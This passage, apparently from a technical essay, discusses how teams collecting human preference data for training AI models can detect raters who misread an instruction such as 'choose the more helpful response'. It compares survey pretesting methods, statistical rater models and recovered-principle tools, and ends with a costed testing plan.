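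The gains would probably be smaller elsewhere, because Pradhan and colleagues played the part of the client and took some of their test images from the same search for ambiguous cases that supplied the examples. A real team would know less about which cases would come up.

For preference data, pilot raters could flag pairs where the instructions don't settle which response is better, or write such pairs themselves. Ana would not flag the spreadsheet pair, since it seems clear to her. Another rater might notice that "helpful" could mean either thing, and one such report is enough to add that reading to the designers' list. Workers in the dog study made more valid submissions when they could see what others had found. Of 15 submissions in each group, 93% were valid with this help and 60% without it, though only about a third or fewer were useful in either group.

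### When examples narrow the rule

Examples can also teach raters a pattern designers did not intend. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets of language questions, most of which crowdworkers had written after seeing examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples in each set of instructions shared one pattern of words, and about 60% of the questions that workers wrote had the same pattern. In one dataset, 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the resulting questions asked for a name with wording like "What is the name...".

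Giving more examples did not necessarily help. In five datasets, all of which used relatively many examples, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. When the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing examples, the patterns became much rarer, which suggests that the examples had caused them.

These workers were writing questions, and people who choose between two finished responses may be less inclined to copy a pattern, but the risk is still plausible. If every example of a helpful response in the guidelines is a one-line fix, raters may conclude that shorter is better, which would replace one misreading of "helpful" ("gives the most information") with another.

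Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, perhaps with a different random selection for each worker. A rating team could include a long response that solves the problem, a short one that does not, and a case in which the user needs background information. The team could also state the principle behind each example, since short labels worked about as well as images in the dog study. The next pilot should include pairs that test for the new suspected reading, such as a long response that fixes the problem and a short one that fixes nothing.

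### Retesting with fresh raters

As with interviews, the team should test a revised instruction on new people, because those in the first round may have learned the intended meaning. Pradhan and colleagues let each worker take part in only one task for a similar reason.

The pairs should be new as well, because raters can answer a diagnostic pair from memory once it appears in the guidelines as an example. Giving some of the fresh raters the old instruction is also useful, because a second group might do better than the first for reasons unrelated to the wording.

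Perneger and colleagues advise testing again with about 30 people after each correction, and warn that the new version may not be better than the old one. If the team tests 59 new raters and none of them shows the misreading, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the workforce would. Fewer than 0.75% of choices would then conflict with the designers' meaning because of that misreading.

Small teams may run out of fresh raters. A team with 40 raters, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, could pilot the first version on 20 of them and keep the other 20 for the revision. Testing half of a small workforce is more likely to catch an unintended reading than the usual formula suggests, because the formula assumes a very large workforce. If two of the 40 raters hold the unintended reading, a random 20 will include at least one of them 76% of the time, compared with 64% if the same share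 of a very large workforce held it.

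## Statistical tests for different readings in pilot data

Diagnostic pairs test a short list of readings that the designers already suspect. With statistical models, designers can look for a wider range of readings in the same pilot data, because the models estimate which features of a response, such as length, accuracy or warmth, correlate with each rater's choices. These models usually require more judgments than diagnostic pairs do, and researchers have tested them mostly on exams, essays and existing preference datasets.

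### Giving each rater separate weights

The Bradley–Terry model gives every response one score that applies to all raters. A rater-specific choice model builds the score from features of the response and lets each rater weight them differently:

P(rater r picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₖ w(r,k) × (x(A,k) − x(B,k))))

Here x(A,k) is the amount of feature k in response A, w(r,k) is the weight rater r gives to that feature, and Σₖ sums over all features. The team supplies each rater's choices and the feature values. It can get these values by counting (length), asking a language model to judge (warmth) or checking by hand (whether a formula works). The statistical model then estimates each rater's weights. A weight near zero means the feature makes little or no difference to that rater's choices.

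In the invented example, the team records whether a response solves the user's problem (1 or 0) and how much information it gives. It measures information in units such that response B, the long explanation of spreadsheet errors, has one more unit than response A, the repaired formula. Suppose the fitted weights fall into two groups:

| Share of raters | Weight on solving the problem | Weight on information | Chance of picking A |
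|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 3 | 8% |

For the larger group, the sum is 3 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, which the formula converts to a 92% chance of picking A. For the smaller group, the sum is −2.5. If A had both fixed the formula and given one more unit of information than B, each group would have picked A 97% of the time, so pairs like that cannot be used to tell the groups apart.

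A pilot seldom yields enough choices to estimate every rater's weights separately. A hierarchical model therefore pulls each rater's estimated weights towards the average, most strongly for raters with few choices. A mixture model assumes a small number of groups and calculates each rater's chance of belonging to each. With the weights in the table, a rater who picks the more informative response on one pair like the spreadsheet pair has an 84% chance of belonging to the smaller group, and a second such choice raises it to 98%. But a rater who has judged only five ordinary pairs has a 44% chance of having seen no conflicting pair. In that case, the rater's estimated chance of belonging to the smaller group stays close to 30%, which is that group's share of all raters.

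In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) fitted rater-specific weights to Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values. The weights improved predictions of held-out choices with only a few examples per person.

Some models include terms for each rater but would still not detect that a rater reads the instructions differently. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents mental healthcare questions annotated by clinicians, adds an offset and a slope for each annotator to a Bradley–Terry model. These terms reduce noise in a single ranking shared by all annotators, and the final probabilities exclude them. Such a model could treat Ana, who reads "helpful" as "informative", as unusually noisy, but it could not represent her different criterion.

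Asking raters about the attributes of each response, as well as their overall preference, can show why they disagree. If two raters agree that response A fixes the formula and response B gives more information, but choose differently, they probably weight those attributes differently. In a small check, *JudgeProfile* (2026) had seven raters choose between responses in 23 pairs and then answer two or three questions about the attributes of each pair. Agreement on a pair ranged from 40% to 100% for the overall choice and from 58% to 100% for the attributes. However, 21 of the pairs were selected because AI judges disagreed about them, so these figures do not show how much raters agree on ordinary pairs.

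### Comparing matched groups on one pair

Exam designers worry about questions that are harder for one group of students than for another group of equal ability, such as a mathematics problem that assumes knowledge of baseball. They call this differential item functioning. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for it in RLHF, since "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They give no formula, but a standard logistic regression adapts easily to preference pairs:

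ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃SG

P is the chance that a rater picks the designers' preferred response on the pair being tested. S is the rater's score, the share of their choices on other pairs that match the designers'. G is the rater's group, for example 0 for one vendor and 1 for another. If the coefficient on G, b₂, is not zero, raters with the same score but different vendors answer the pair differently. The coefficient on S × G, b₃, shows whether that gap changes with the score. The team fits the model with and without the b₂ and b₃ terms and tests whether including them improves the fit by more than chance would.

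Suppose 10% of one vendor's raters and 50% of the other's hold the unintended reading. If nobody slips, 90% of the first group and 50% of the second pick the fix on a conflicting pair, which is a ninefold difference in odds, or a b₂ of about −2.2. A simple comparison of the two percentages would need about 20 raters from each vendor for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. If the team tested 40 pairs and corrected for the number of tests, it would need about 42 from each.

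The test will miss the difference between vendors if S includes many other conflicting pairs. Misreaders then get lower scores, so the regression compares misreaders at one vendor with misreaders at the other, who answer alike. The team should therefore calculate S from pairs on which both readings favour the same response, which again requires some idea of what the other reading is.

The team also has to name the groups in advance. If 30% of the raters at each vendor misread the instruction, a test comparing vendors would find no difference. Language, country and the version of the instructions are other natural groupings. A team that has used written probes could instead group raters by the meaning they gave for "helpful", to test whether raters who describe different readings also choose differently.

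### Separating strict raters from unusual ones

Essay scoring has a related problem, because a low mark may come from a weak essay, a strict rater or a rater who applies one criterion unusually. The many-facet Rasch model separates these influences. For a rater who is deciding between a score of k and the score just below it, the model says:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality of the essay − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

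All four quantities are in log-odds. Where an average rater is equally likely to give a 3 or a 4, a rater who is half a unit more severe gives the 4 only 38% of the time. The model requires scores on several criteria, with enough overlap between raters to distinguish a strict rater from one who happened to receive poor essays. It estimates one severity figure per rater, among other outputs. Analysts then add a term for each combination of rater and criterion. A large value means that the rater is stricter or more lenient on that criterion than they usually are.

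*Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) applied the model to an exam in German as a foreign language. The raters differed strongly in severity. Each rater was fairly consistent overall but much less consistent in using particular criteria.

In 2008, Eckes asked 64 raters who scored the exam's writing section how important they considered each of nine criteria, such as fluency, completeness and grammatical correctness. A cluster analysis sorted them into six types with distinct priorities, even though they all had experience with the same exam and shared a set of criteria. The study recorded what raters said was important, which may differ from what influenced their scores.

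A rater's severity rarely changes which of two responses they pick, so a team using this model would have to collect separate scores for each response in its pilot, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer2.

Even then, the term for rater and criterion could miss Ana's misreading. Suppose she scores long explanations two points too high for helpfulness and short fixes two points too low. If the pilot contains equal numbers of each, her average severity on helpfulness looks normal. Her misreading would show up in the model's fit statistics, which measure how far a rater's individual scores fall from the model's predictions. If the team thought to add a term for response type, it could then reveal the pattern.

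### Recovering rules from the choices

The methods described so far require someone to choose the features. Newer tools use a language model to propose them, which could reveal a reading the designers have not imagined.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turn a set of choices into a short list of written principles, called a constitution:

1. A language model looks at each pair and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
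2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair.
5. The software keeps the principles that match the most choices, after subtracting the ones they get wrong.

To test a constitution, the researchers gave it to a language model and counted how many of the original choices the model reproduced. They compared this count with the number the model reproduced when they simply asked it for the better response.

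| Choices | With the recovered principles | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs | 87% | 38% |
| AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences | 68% | 73% |
| AlpacaEval with every choice reversed | 66% | 27% |
| One regional group in the PRISM dataset | 77% | 58% |

The principles did not improve predictions of the ordinary AlpacaEval choices, which the model already predicted well. However, three of the six runs produced a principle that favoured verbose or redundant responses, which a designer is unlikely to have asked for.

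The PRISM result resembles the invented example. The regional group's principles favoured concise responses, while a second group's often asked for more detail. Using the second group's principles, the model reproduced only 50% of the regional group's choices. But the regional group's data had 30 pairs, and the researchers tested the principles on the same pairs used to derive them.

Findeis and colleagues also wrote constitutions for two individual users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between AI responses, from 9 and 12 choices. The share of reproduced choices rose from 83% to 93% for one user and from 89% to 94% for the other. With so few choices, these gains amount to about one extra choice for the first user and half a choice, averaged over six runs, for the second. Groups of raters are therefore a more realistic target than individuals. They estimate that repeating most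 of their main experiments would cost about $52.

Movva and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two responses in each pair, without using the raters' choices. This small neural network describes each pair using about 4 of 32 features. A language model then names the features, and a logistic regression on the choices estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

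Across seven datasets, these features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. In 5,000 pairs with explanations written by raters, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The apparent meaning of a good response varies considerably between datasets. Among Reddit users, offering anecdotes and encouragement rather than actionable guidance raised a response's win rate by 10 percentage points. In Community Alignment, giving actionable steps rather than abstract advice about mindset raised it by 17 points. The datasets also differ in their prompts and purposes, so these differences do not show that people read the same instruction differently.

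This tool has a serious weakness in the invented example. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical summaries of text are unlikely to capture correctness. The tool might therefore detect that some raters like more information but miss that others care whether the formula works. The team would have to add correctness as a feature. It would also need pairs in which only one response works, because no method can estimate a preference about something that never varies within a pair.

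### Choices between conflicting principles

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, took pairs of responses from two safety datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They asked GPT-4o which response in each pair better followed each of 21 written principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and compared its answers with the human choices in the datasets.

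The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. For these pairs, the researchers estimated how highly raters ranked each principle, using a formula like Bradley–Terry:

P(raters side with principle c over principle d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w(c) − w(d))))

In the HH-RLHF data, raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. "Be helpful" ranked near the bottom, as one would expect in the harmlessness part of the dataset.

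On other pairs, at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, but human raters still picked the other response 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) would describe them as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles.

Neither description fits these raters well, because the researchers took the 21 principles from a separate project, and Anthropic's crowdworkers had largely used their own idea of harmfulness. GPT-4o also supplied the "correct" answers, so when it acted as a rater it was being compared with itself and went against the consensus less than 1% of the time. The 28.9% is therefore a rate of disagreement between crowdworkers and one AI model. The measure would be more useful to a team that had given its raters the principles and checked a sample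 of the model's judgments by hand.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) looked for intended and unintended features in a finished reward model. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the HH-RLHF responses for 19 features, including the two intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness. A regression estimated how much each feature changed the reward. Harmlessness raised it by 2.09 points, but had lowered it by 0.85 points in an earlier version of the model not trained on this dataset.

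After training, the reward model still preferred the response that the human had rejected in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human on 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with the human both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed both times. Revel and colleagues infer that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters'. A team could use these disagreements to choose which pairs to ask raters about in interviews, although some will just be raters' mistakes.

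### Features that occur together

All of these methods can attribute a choice to the wrong feature. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that class sizes or the liberal arts mattered and that alphabetical order did not, but a standard choice model treats all these differences as equally plausible causes.

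Length and information pose this problem for a rating team. Revel and colleagues check for it by calculating R², the share of a feature's variation that the other features explain, and dropping the feature if 1/(1 − R²) is above 5. If length explained 85% of the variation in information, the figure would be 6.7 and information would be dropped. The analysis would then attribute Ana's choices to length. Keeping both features would make the uncertainty in their weights about 2.6 times as large as if they were unrelated. Diagnostic pairs that separate length from information are a better solution.

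A list of named features may also leave out most of what distinguishes two responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues used a language model to find features that captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for AI responses. Much of the remaining variation may not matter to raters, but the statistical model cannot weight a feature that nobody has measured.

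### Asking raters and designers about the weights

Like diagnostic pairs, fitted weights cannot show whether a rater has misread the instruction, as Ana has, or disagrees with it, as Dev does.

The system built by Wojtowicz and colleagues shows people what it has inferred about their preferences after each choice and lets them confirm or change it. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, a model restricted to the named features predicted new choices better than one restricted to random directions in the data, and people's corrections could improve its predictions further. A rating team could show Ana the statement "You prefer responses that give more information" and ask whether she was following the instruction or her own view, but it should wait until she has finished rating.

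If all raters share a misreading, a mixture model finds one group, differential item functioning shows no gap between vendors, and the Rasch model flags no rater as unusual. A recovered principle such as "choose the more informative response" might alert the designers, but the intended principle, "choose the response that solves the problem", would also seem to fit. The two readings agree on 85% of pairs, so the intended principle would reproduce 85% of the raters' choices even if none of them were applying it. That is more than Inverse Constitutional AI achieved on the AlpacaEval or PRISM choices, and a team could easily accept it as confirmation that the raters understood the instruction.

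The team can also expose the error by fitting weights to the designers' own answers on a sample of ordinary pairs. The designers' answers should give more weight to solving the problem, and the raters' answers more to information. The comparison may instead show that the designers share the raters' preferences, as Stiennon and colleagues mostly did with news summaries. In that case, the team should decide which standard it wants before judging whether its raters have misread the instruction.

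## Which method would catch which kind of misreading

Few teams can run interviews, think-aloud sessions, written probes, pilots and statistical modelling, so they need to know what each method is likely to miss. Survey researchers have compared methods, usually including expert review, behaviour coding and interviews, by testing the same questions with each. They found that different methods often flag different questions.

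### Expert review and behaviour coding

In expert review, specialists in questionnaire design read the draft questions and note likely problems, without involving any respondents. Some rely on their own judgment, and others use a checklist such as the Questionnaire Appraisal System, which has 26 checks for each question. For a rating project, the reviewers could be people who have designed other annotation tasks. One of them might ask whether background information counts as help when raters are told to "choose the more helpful response".

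In behaviour coding, coders listen to recordings of survey interviews and note, for each question, whether the interviewer reads it as written and whether the respondent hedges, asks for clarification or gives an answer that doesn't fit the format. A common rule is to treat a question as faulty if these problems occur more than 15% of the time.

*Conducting Small-Scale Multimethod Questionnaire Evaluation* (Ridolfo and Thompson, 2023) describes a case at the US National Agricultural Statistics Service. Users of its grain statistics worried that two surveys were counting the same grain twice. In 16 cognitive interviews, farmers understood that the farm survey asked only about grain stored on their own farms. Coders then studied 60 recorded telephone interviews and found that the interviewers made major changes to the wording about half the time, often dropping the phrase that limited a question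 to the farm. The farmers' answers showed little sign of difficulty.

Ridolfo and Thompson note that behaviour coding can miss respondents' problems when the answers look plausible. This is a serious limitation for rating, where both A and B look plausible. A team could log how long raters take and how often they open the guidelines, but this would be more likely to catch Ben, who clicks without reading, than Ana, who reads carefully but takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

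The grain survey also shows that people at work may hear a different question from the one the team tested. If a vendor's trainer sums up the guidelines as "pick the one that gives them more", raters could misread an instruction even if it did well in interviews. So a team should test its instructions together with the vendor's training material.

### Different methods flag different questions

In an early comparison, Presser and Blair (1994) tested one questionnaire with expert panels, cognitive interviews, behaviour coding and conventional pretests, in which interviewers try out a questionnaire and report back. *Evaluating Survey Questions* (Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, 2012) summarises the results. Expert panels were the most cost-effective method, and they gave more consistent results than cognitive interviews when each was repeated. Conventional pretests and behaviour coding found the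 most problems for interviewers. The most common problems overall concerned what the questions meant to respondents. Presser and Blair did not independently check whether the problems they counted were real.

The panels and the interviews also involved different people, so the results could reflect the people as much as the methods. Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth (2005) separated the two in *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods* by having researchers at three organisations each use expert review, the appraisal checklist and cognitive interviews on a total of 83 questions about household expenses, transport and the environment.

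The checklist flagged a problem 98% of the time, so it could hardly distinguish good questions from bad ones. Expert review flagged a problem 52% of the time and interviews 49%, but they often flagged different questions, and the correlation between them was only 0.27. Rothgeb and colleagues had no data to show which problems were real. They suggest that the questions may have had so many faults that each method found a different subset.

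In the 15 worst questions, 51% of the problems found in interviews were unclear topics and vague or undefined terms, which could lead raters to misread a criterion. These faults made up 29% of the problems found by expert review and 25% of those found with the checklist.

### Which methods predict bad data

Yan and colleagues compared the methods' results with the quality of people's answers. They used 15 questions in five sets of three. Each set measured one thing, such as how willing people's neighbours are to help. Four experts rated every question, and interviewers tested each one in about 15 cognitive interviews. An interview counted as finding a problem only if both the interviewer and an observer saw one.

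The researchers then ran two web surveys, with 3,000 and 2,410 respondents, and measured each question's validity by how strongly its answers correlated with those to a related question. For six of the questions, they also measured reliability by surveying roughly 2,000 people again about five weeks later.

Questions that caused trouble in more interviews had lower validity, with a correlation of −0.56. With only 15 questions, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.07 to −0.83. Expert ratings predicted validity less well. The questions experts rated as poor had slightly higher validity, although this could easily be chance.

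Experts and interviewers largely agreed on which questions were hard to answer from memory (correlation 0.86), but not on which had comprehension problems (−0.09). A rating team should therefore not assume that an expert would find the same misreadings as an interviewer.

The researchers had deliberately worsened two of the questions. In one, they replaced "willing to help their neighbors" with the vaguer "willing to help other people". This version ranked worst only in the interviews. It caused problems in 40% of them, compared with 27% and 21% for the other two versions. But its validity was about the same as theirs. A vague phrase can cause problems in an interview and still make little difference to the answers, just as a misread criterion makes no difference on pairs where both readings favour the same response. The second worsened question, about reading books, did not rank worst in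 its set by any method.

Maitland (2015), in *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions*, reached nearly the opposite result using questions from earlier studies that had checked people's answers against records. Expert review alone explained 36% of the variation in accuracy between questions, the checklist 10% and interviews 7%. All three together explained 41%.

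The two studies tested different questions, used different experts and defined quality differently. Records can confirm only factual answers, such as whether an event took place, whereas several of Yan and colleagues' questions asked about attitudes. Judging which response is more helpful seems closer to reporting an attitude than a fact, so a rating team has some reason to favour interviews, but the evidence is thin.

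Maitland also analysed 88 questions from a 2006 survey. Combining the problems of meaning found by expert review, the checklist and interviews best predicted when respondents would ask for clarification. Ana would not ask, because the instruction seems clear to her. For 53 of the questions, Maitland measured how consistently people answered when asked again two weeks later. The best predictors of consistency were problems with recall, response categories and sensitive topics, along with a software tool's quality score, but not problems with the meaning of terms. That would make sense if people who misunderstand a word tend to misunderstand it the same way twice.

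Yan and colleagues recommend using several methods, as does Maitland. Survey researchers have trouble resolving disagreements between methods because they rarely know the true answers. A rating team, however, can use diagnostic pairs to settle the question when an interviewer suspects a misreading and an expert doubts it.

### The missing experiment on raters

No published study appears to have interviewed raters about an instruction, revised it in response, and measured the effect on preference data or a trained model. Earlier work covers parts of this sequence. Stiennon and colleagues discussed disagreements with labelers before writing instructions for their summary project, but they changed several other things at the same time. Kern and colleagues studied how changes in screen layout affected the models trained on the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed raters' training and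 the wording of a question, and studied the resulting reward functions. Neither of the last two projects used interviews to decide what to change.

Without such a study, nobody knows how often an interviewer would notice a misreading like Ana's, how many raters would choose differently after a revision, or how the finished model would change. A team might get a better model by spending the same money on more pairs.

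Survey research does not fully settle whether testing improves questions either. Presser and colleagues wrote in 2004 that little was known about how far pretests lead to better questionnaires. In the same year, Forsyth, Rothgeb and Willis reported a randomised telephone survey that compared some of the worst questions from their earlier study with revised versions. Yan and colleagues summarise the findings:

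- Questions that had seemed difficult for respondents in testing also caused them many problems in the survey.
- Interviewers reported that respondents had significantly less trouble with the revised questions.
- Behaviour coding found fewer problems with the revised questions, and fewer went unanswered, but neither change was statistically significant.
- Interviewers reported more problems of their own with the revised questions.

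The testing had therefore identified real problems, but the revisions were only partly successful.

### How the methods would perform with raters

The table rates how likely each method is to expose an unintended reading of "helpful". For these ratings, a split reading is one that 30% of raters hold, and a rare reading is one that 5% hold. "Good" means the method would probably expose the reading, "fair" means it might, and "poor" means it probably would not.

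The ratings assume three expert reviewers, 12 interviews, 12 think-aloud sessions, written probes for 200 raters, and a pilot in which 60 raters judge 40 pairs each. The diagnostic version of the pilot includes five pairs that raters would judge differently depending on which suspected reading of the instructions they follow.

The term in brackets gives the basis for each rating. "AI raters" means researchers measured something relevant in people's judgments of AI responses, "elsewhere" means they measured it in surveys, essays or other tasks, and "inferred" means the rating is based on reasoning or arithmetic.

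| Method | Split reading | Shared misreading | Rare reading | Reading the rater cannot put into words | Cost (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Fair (elsewhere) | Fair (inferred) | Poor (elsewhere) | Fair (inferred) | $600 |
| Cognitive interviews | Good (elsewhere) | Good (inferred) | Poor (elsewhere) | Poor (elsewhere) | $4,100 |
| Think-aloud | Fair (elsewhere) | Fair (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | Fair (elsewhere) | $6,500 |
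| Written probes | Good (elsewhere) | Good (inferred) | Good (elsewhere) | Poor (inferred) | $2,300 |
| Ordinary pilot | Poor (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | $5,800 |
| Pilot with diagnostic pairs | Good if suspected (elsewhere) | Good if suspected (inferred) | Good if suspected (inferred) | Good if suspected (inferred) | $6,800 |
| Statistical tests | Fair (AI raters) | Poor without designers' answers (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | Fair (AI raters) | $1,000 plus a pilot |

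Only the statistical tests have direct evidence from people who rate AI outputs, and that evidence is incomplete. Findeis and colleagues recovered different principles from different groups' choices, but no one knew how those people had interpreted their instructions.

**Split readings.** If 30% of raters hold a misreading and interviewers notice it half the time it occurs, 12 interviews have an 86% chance of exposing it. Written probes get a good rating because Lenzner and Neuert found similar rates of definite misreadings on the web and in interviews. Think-aloud sessions get only a fair rating because a rater may mention features of a response without revealing how they understand the criterion. After an ordinary pilot, the team would probably think the instructions were working, because agreement would still be high.

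When raters all misread an instruction the same way, agreement statistics and mixture models have little to detect because the raters do not differ. Interviews, written probes and pilots can reveal the misreading if the team compares the raters' descriptions or choices with the designers' own.

Yan and colleagues' results give another reason for caution about statistical models. The researchers used latent class analysis, a kind of mixture model, to estimate how often each question produces wrong answers. The questions with the highest estimated error rates tended to have the highest validity, the reverse of what they expected. The model assumes that a person's errors on different questions are unrelated, but a rater who misreads "helpful" would make related errors on many pairs.

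**Rare readings.** The same 12 interviews have only a 26% chance of exposing a reading that 5% of raters hold, so written probes are a better choice. Diagnostic pairs also work well with 60 raters, provided the team has thought of the reading. Experts are likely to miss unusual readings. Yan and colleagues report that in a 2005 study by Jansen and Hak, interviews that combined thinking aloud with probes revealed more problems in questions about alcohol than expert review did, including unexpected ones that came from unusual drinking patterns and local norms. An expert on annotation could similarly overlook what "helpful" means to raters in another country.

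**Readings that raters cannot put into words.** A rater may favour long explanations without knowing it, and would then describe the intended reading to an interviewer in good faith. Diagnostic pairs test the rater's choice, so the rater does not need to be able to explain it. If nobody suspects the reading, thinking aloud may provide a clue, as it did with one of Lumley's essay raters, and statistical tools such as Inverse Constitutional AI can suggest candidate readings.

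The costs are based on rates of $100 an hour for researchers and reviewers and $40 an hour for raters. They also assume that each reviewer spends two hours on the instructions, each interview takes three hours of a researcher's time, and each pair in a pilot takes a rater three minutes. A team that already plans to run a pilot would pay only about $1,000 more to write and check the diagnostic pairs. Saris (2012), in *Evaluation Procedures for Survey Questions*, suggests first considering how much data each method requires, and expert review has an advantage because it requires none.

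### What to do first on a fixed budget

A team with about $20,000 could use it as follows.

| Step | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert review | Fix obvious faults before involving raters | $600 |
| 2. Twelve interviews | Discover how raters read the criterion | $4,080 |
| 3. Pilot with diagnostic pairs, 60 raters | Count how many apply each reading | $6,800 |
| 4. Written questions at the end of the pilot | Check for readings the pairs do not test | $700 |
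| 5. Statistical tests on the pilot data | Look for readings that raters did not mention | $1,000 |
| 6. Second pilot after revision, 60 new raters | Check that the new wording works | $6,800 |
| Total | | $19,980 |

Expert review comes first because it is cheap and may catch obvious faults that interviewers would otherwise hear about repeatedly. It cannot replace contact with raters. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Supporting Document A Census Bureau Standard*, its rules for testing questionnaires, requires some testing with respondents.

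Interviews should come before the pilot because the pilot can only count readings that its pairs distinguish. If the designers tested only for raters who choose the longest or the friendliest response, and kept the amount of information equal in every pair, Ana could easily pass, and the result would not show that their list of readings was incomplete.

If the team discovered Ana's reading in interviews held after the pilot, it would need new pairs, 60 new raters and another $6,800 to find out how common that reading was. Holding the interviews first gives the team an 86% chance of knowing about that reading when it designs the pilot.

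Running a pilot before the interviews also has some merit, because the pilot choices could show interviewers which pairs cause disagreement and save them time on easy ones. A team can get most of this benefit without a full pilot. The designers and a few raters each judge 40 ordinary pairs, and the interviewers then use some of the pairs on which the two groups disagree.

The second pilot is expensive but worth running, because revisions often fail to improve on the original. DeMaio and Landreth had three teams test the same questionnaire and revise it. Yan and colleagues report that only one of the three revised versions had fewer problems than the original in a further round of interviews. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Evaluating Survey Questions* (2016), an inventory of methods that US agencies use, describes a cycle in which researchers test each revision and revise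 again if necessary.

A team with half as much money should shrink the pilots before dropping the interviews. Thirty pilot raters are almost certain to include someone with a reading that 30% of the workforce holds. Adding more raters won't expose a reading that neither the pairs nor the follow-up questions test. Think-aloud sessions are the easiest method to leave out, because they cost more than interviews and are less likely to reveal how a rater defines the criterion. They are more useful when raters describe the intended reading correctly but keep making choices that contradict it.

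The full plan uses 132 different raters, so a company with 40 would need much smaller rounds.

### Whether testing costs too much

Whether it is worth spending $20,000 and several weeks on the wording of an instruction depends on the size of the project and on what the team would do if it discovered a misreading later.

Take the contract of around $500,000 that Lambert describes. The testing plan would cost 4% of that. Suppose the plan has an 80% chance of catching a serious misreading, the revised instruction then works, and without testing the team would discover the problem only after collecting all its data. If it then had to relabel everything at the original price, the testing would pay for itself as long as the chance of a serious misreading was at least 5%:

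$19,980 / (0.8 × $500,000) = 0.05

However, relabeling everything would often be wasteful. In the invented example, the two readings conflict on only 15% of pairs. Relabeling only those pairs would cost about $75,000, which would raise the break-even chance to 33%. Finding them would add to the cost, because someone would have to sort the whole dataset by which response solves the problem and which gives more information. Even so, the full plan is not clearly worth its cost for a team that expects few problems and could repair them selectively.

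Many teams would never discover the misreading, or would decide not to correct it. They would save the cost of relabeling, but their model would learn from choices that partly reflect the wrong standard. Nobody has measured how much this harms the quality of a finished model, so the calculation cannot include it.

The full plan would double the cost of a $20,000 dataset, while expert review and five interviews would cost about $2,300. If interviewers notice a rater's misreading half the time, five interviews have a 97% chance of exposing one that all raters share and a 56% chance of exposing one that 30% share. A small team that can afford only the review and interviews would still have a good chance of catching the misreading that affects the most choices.
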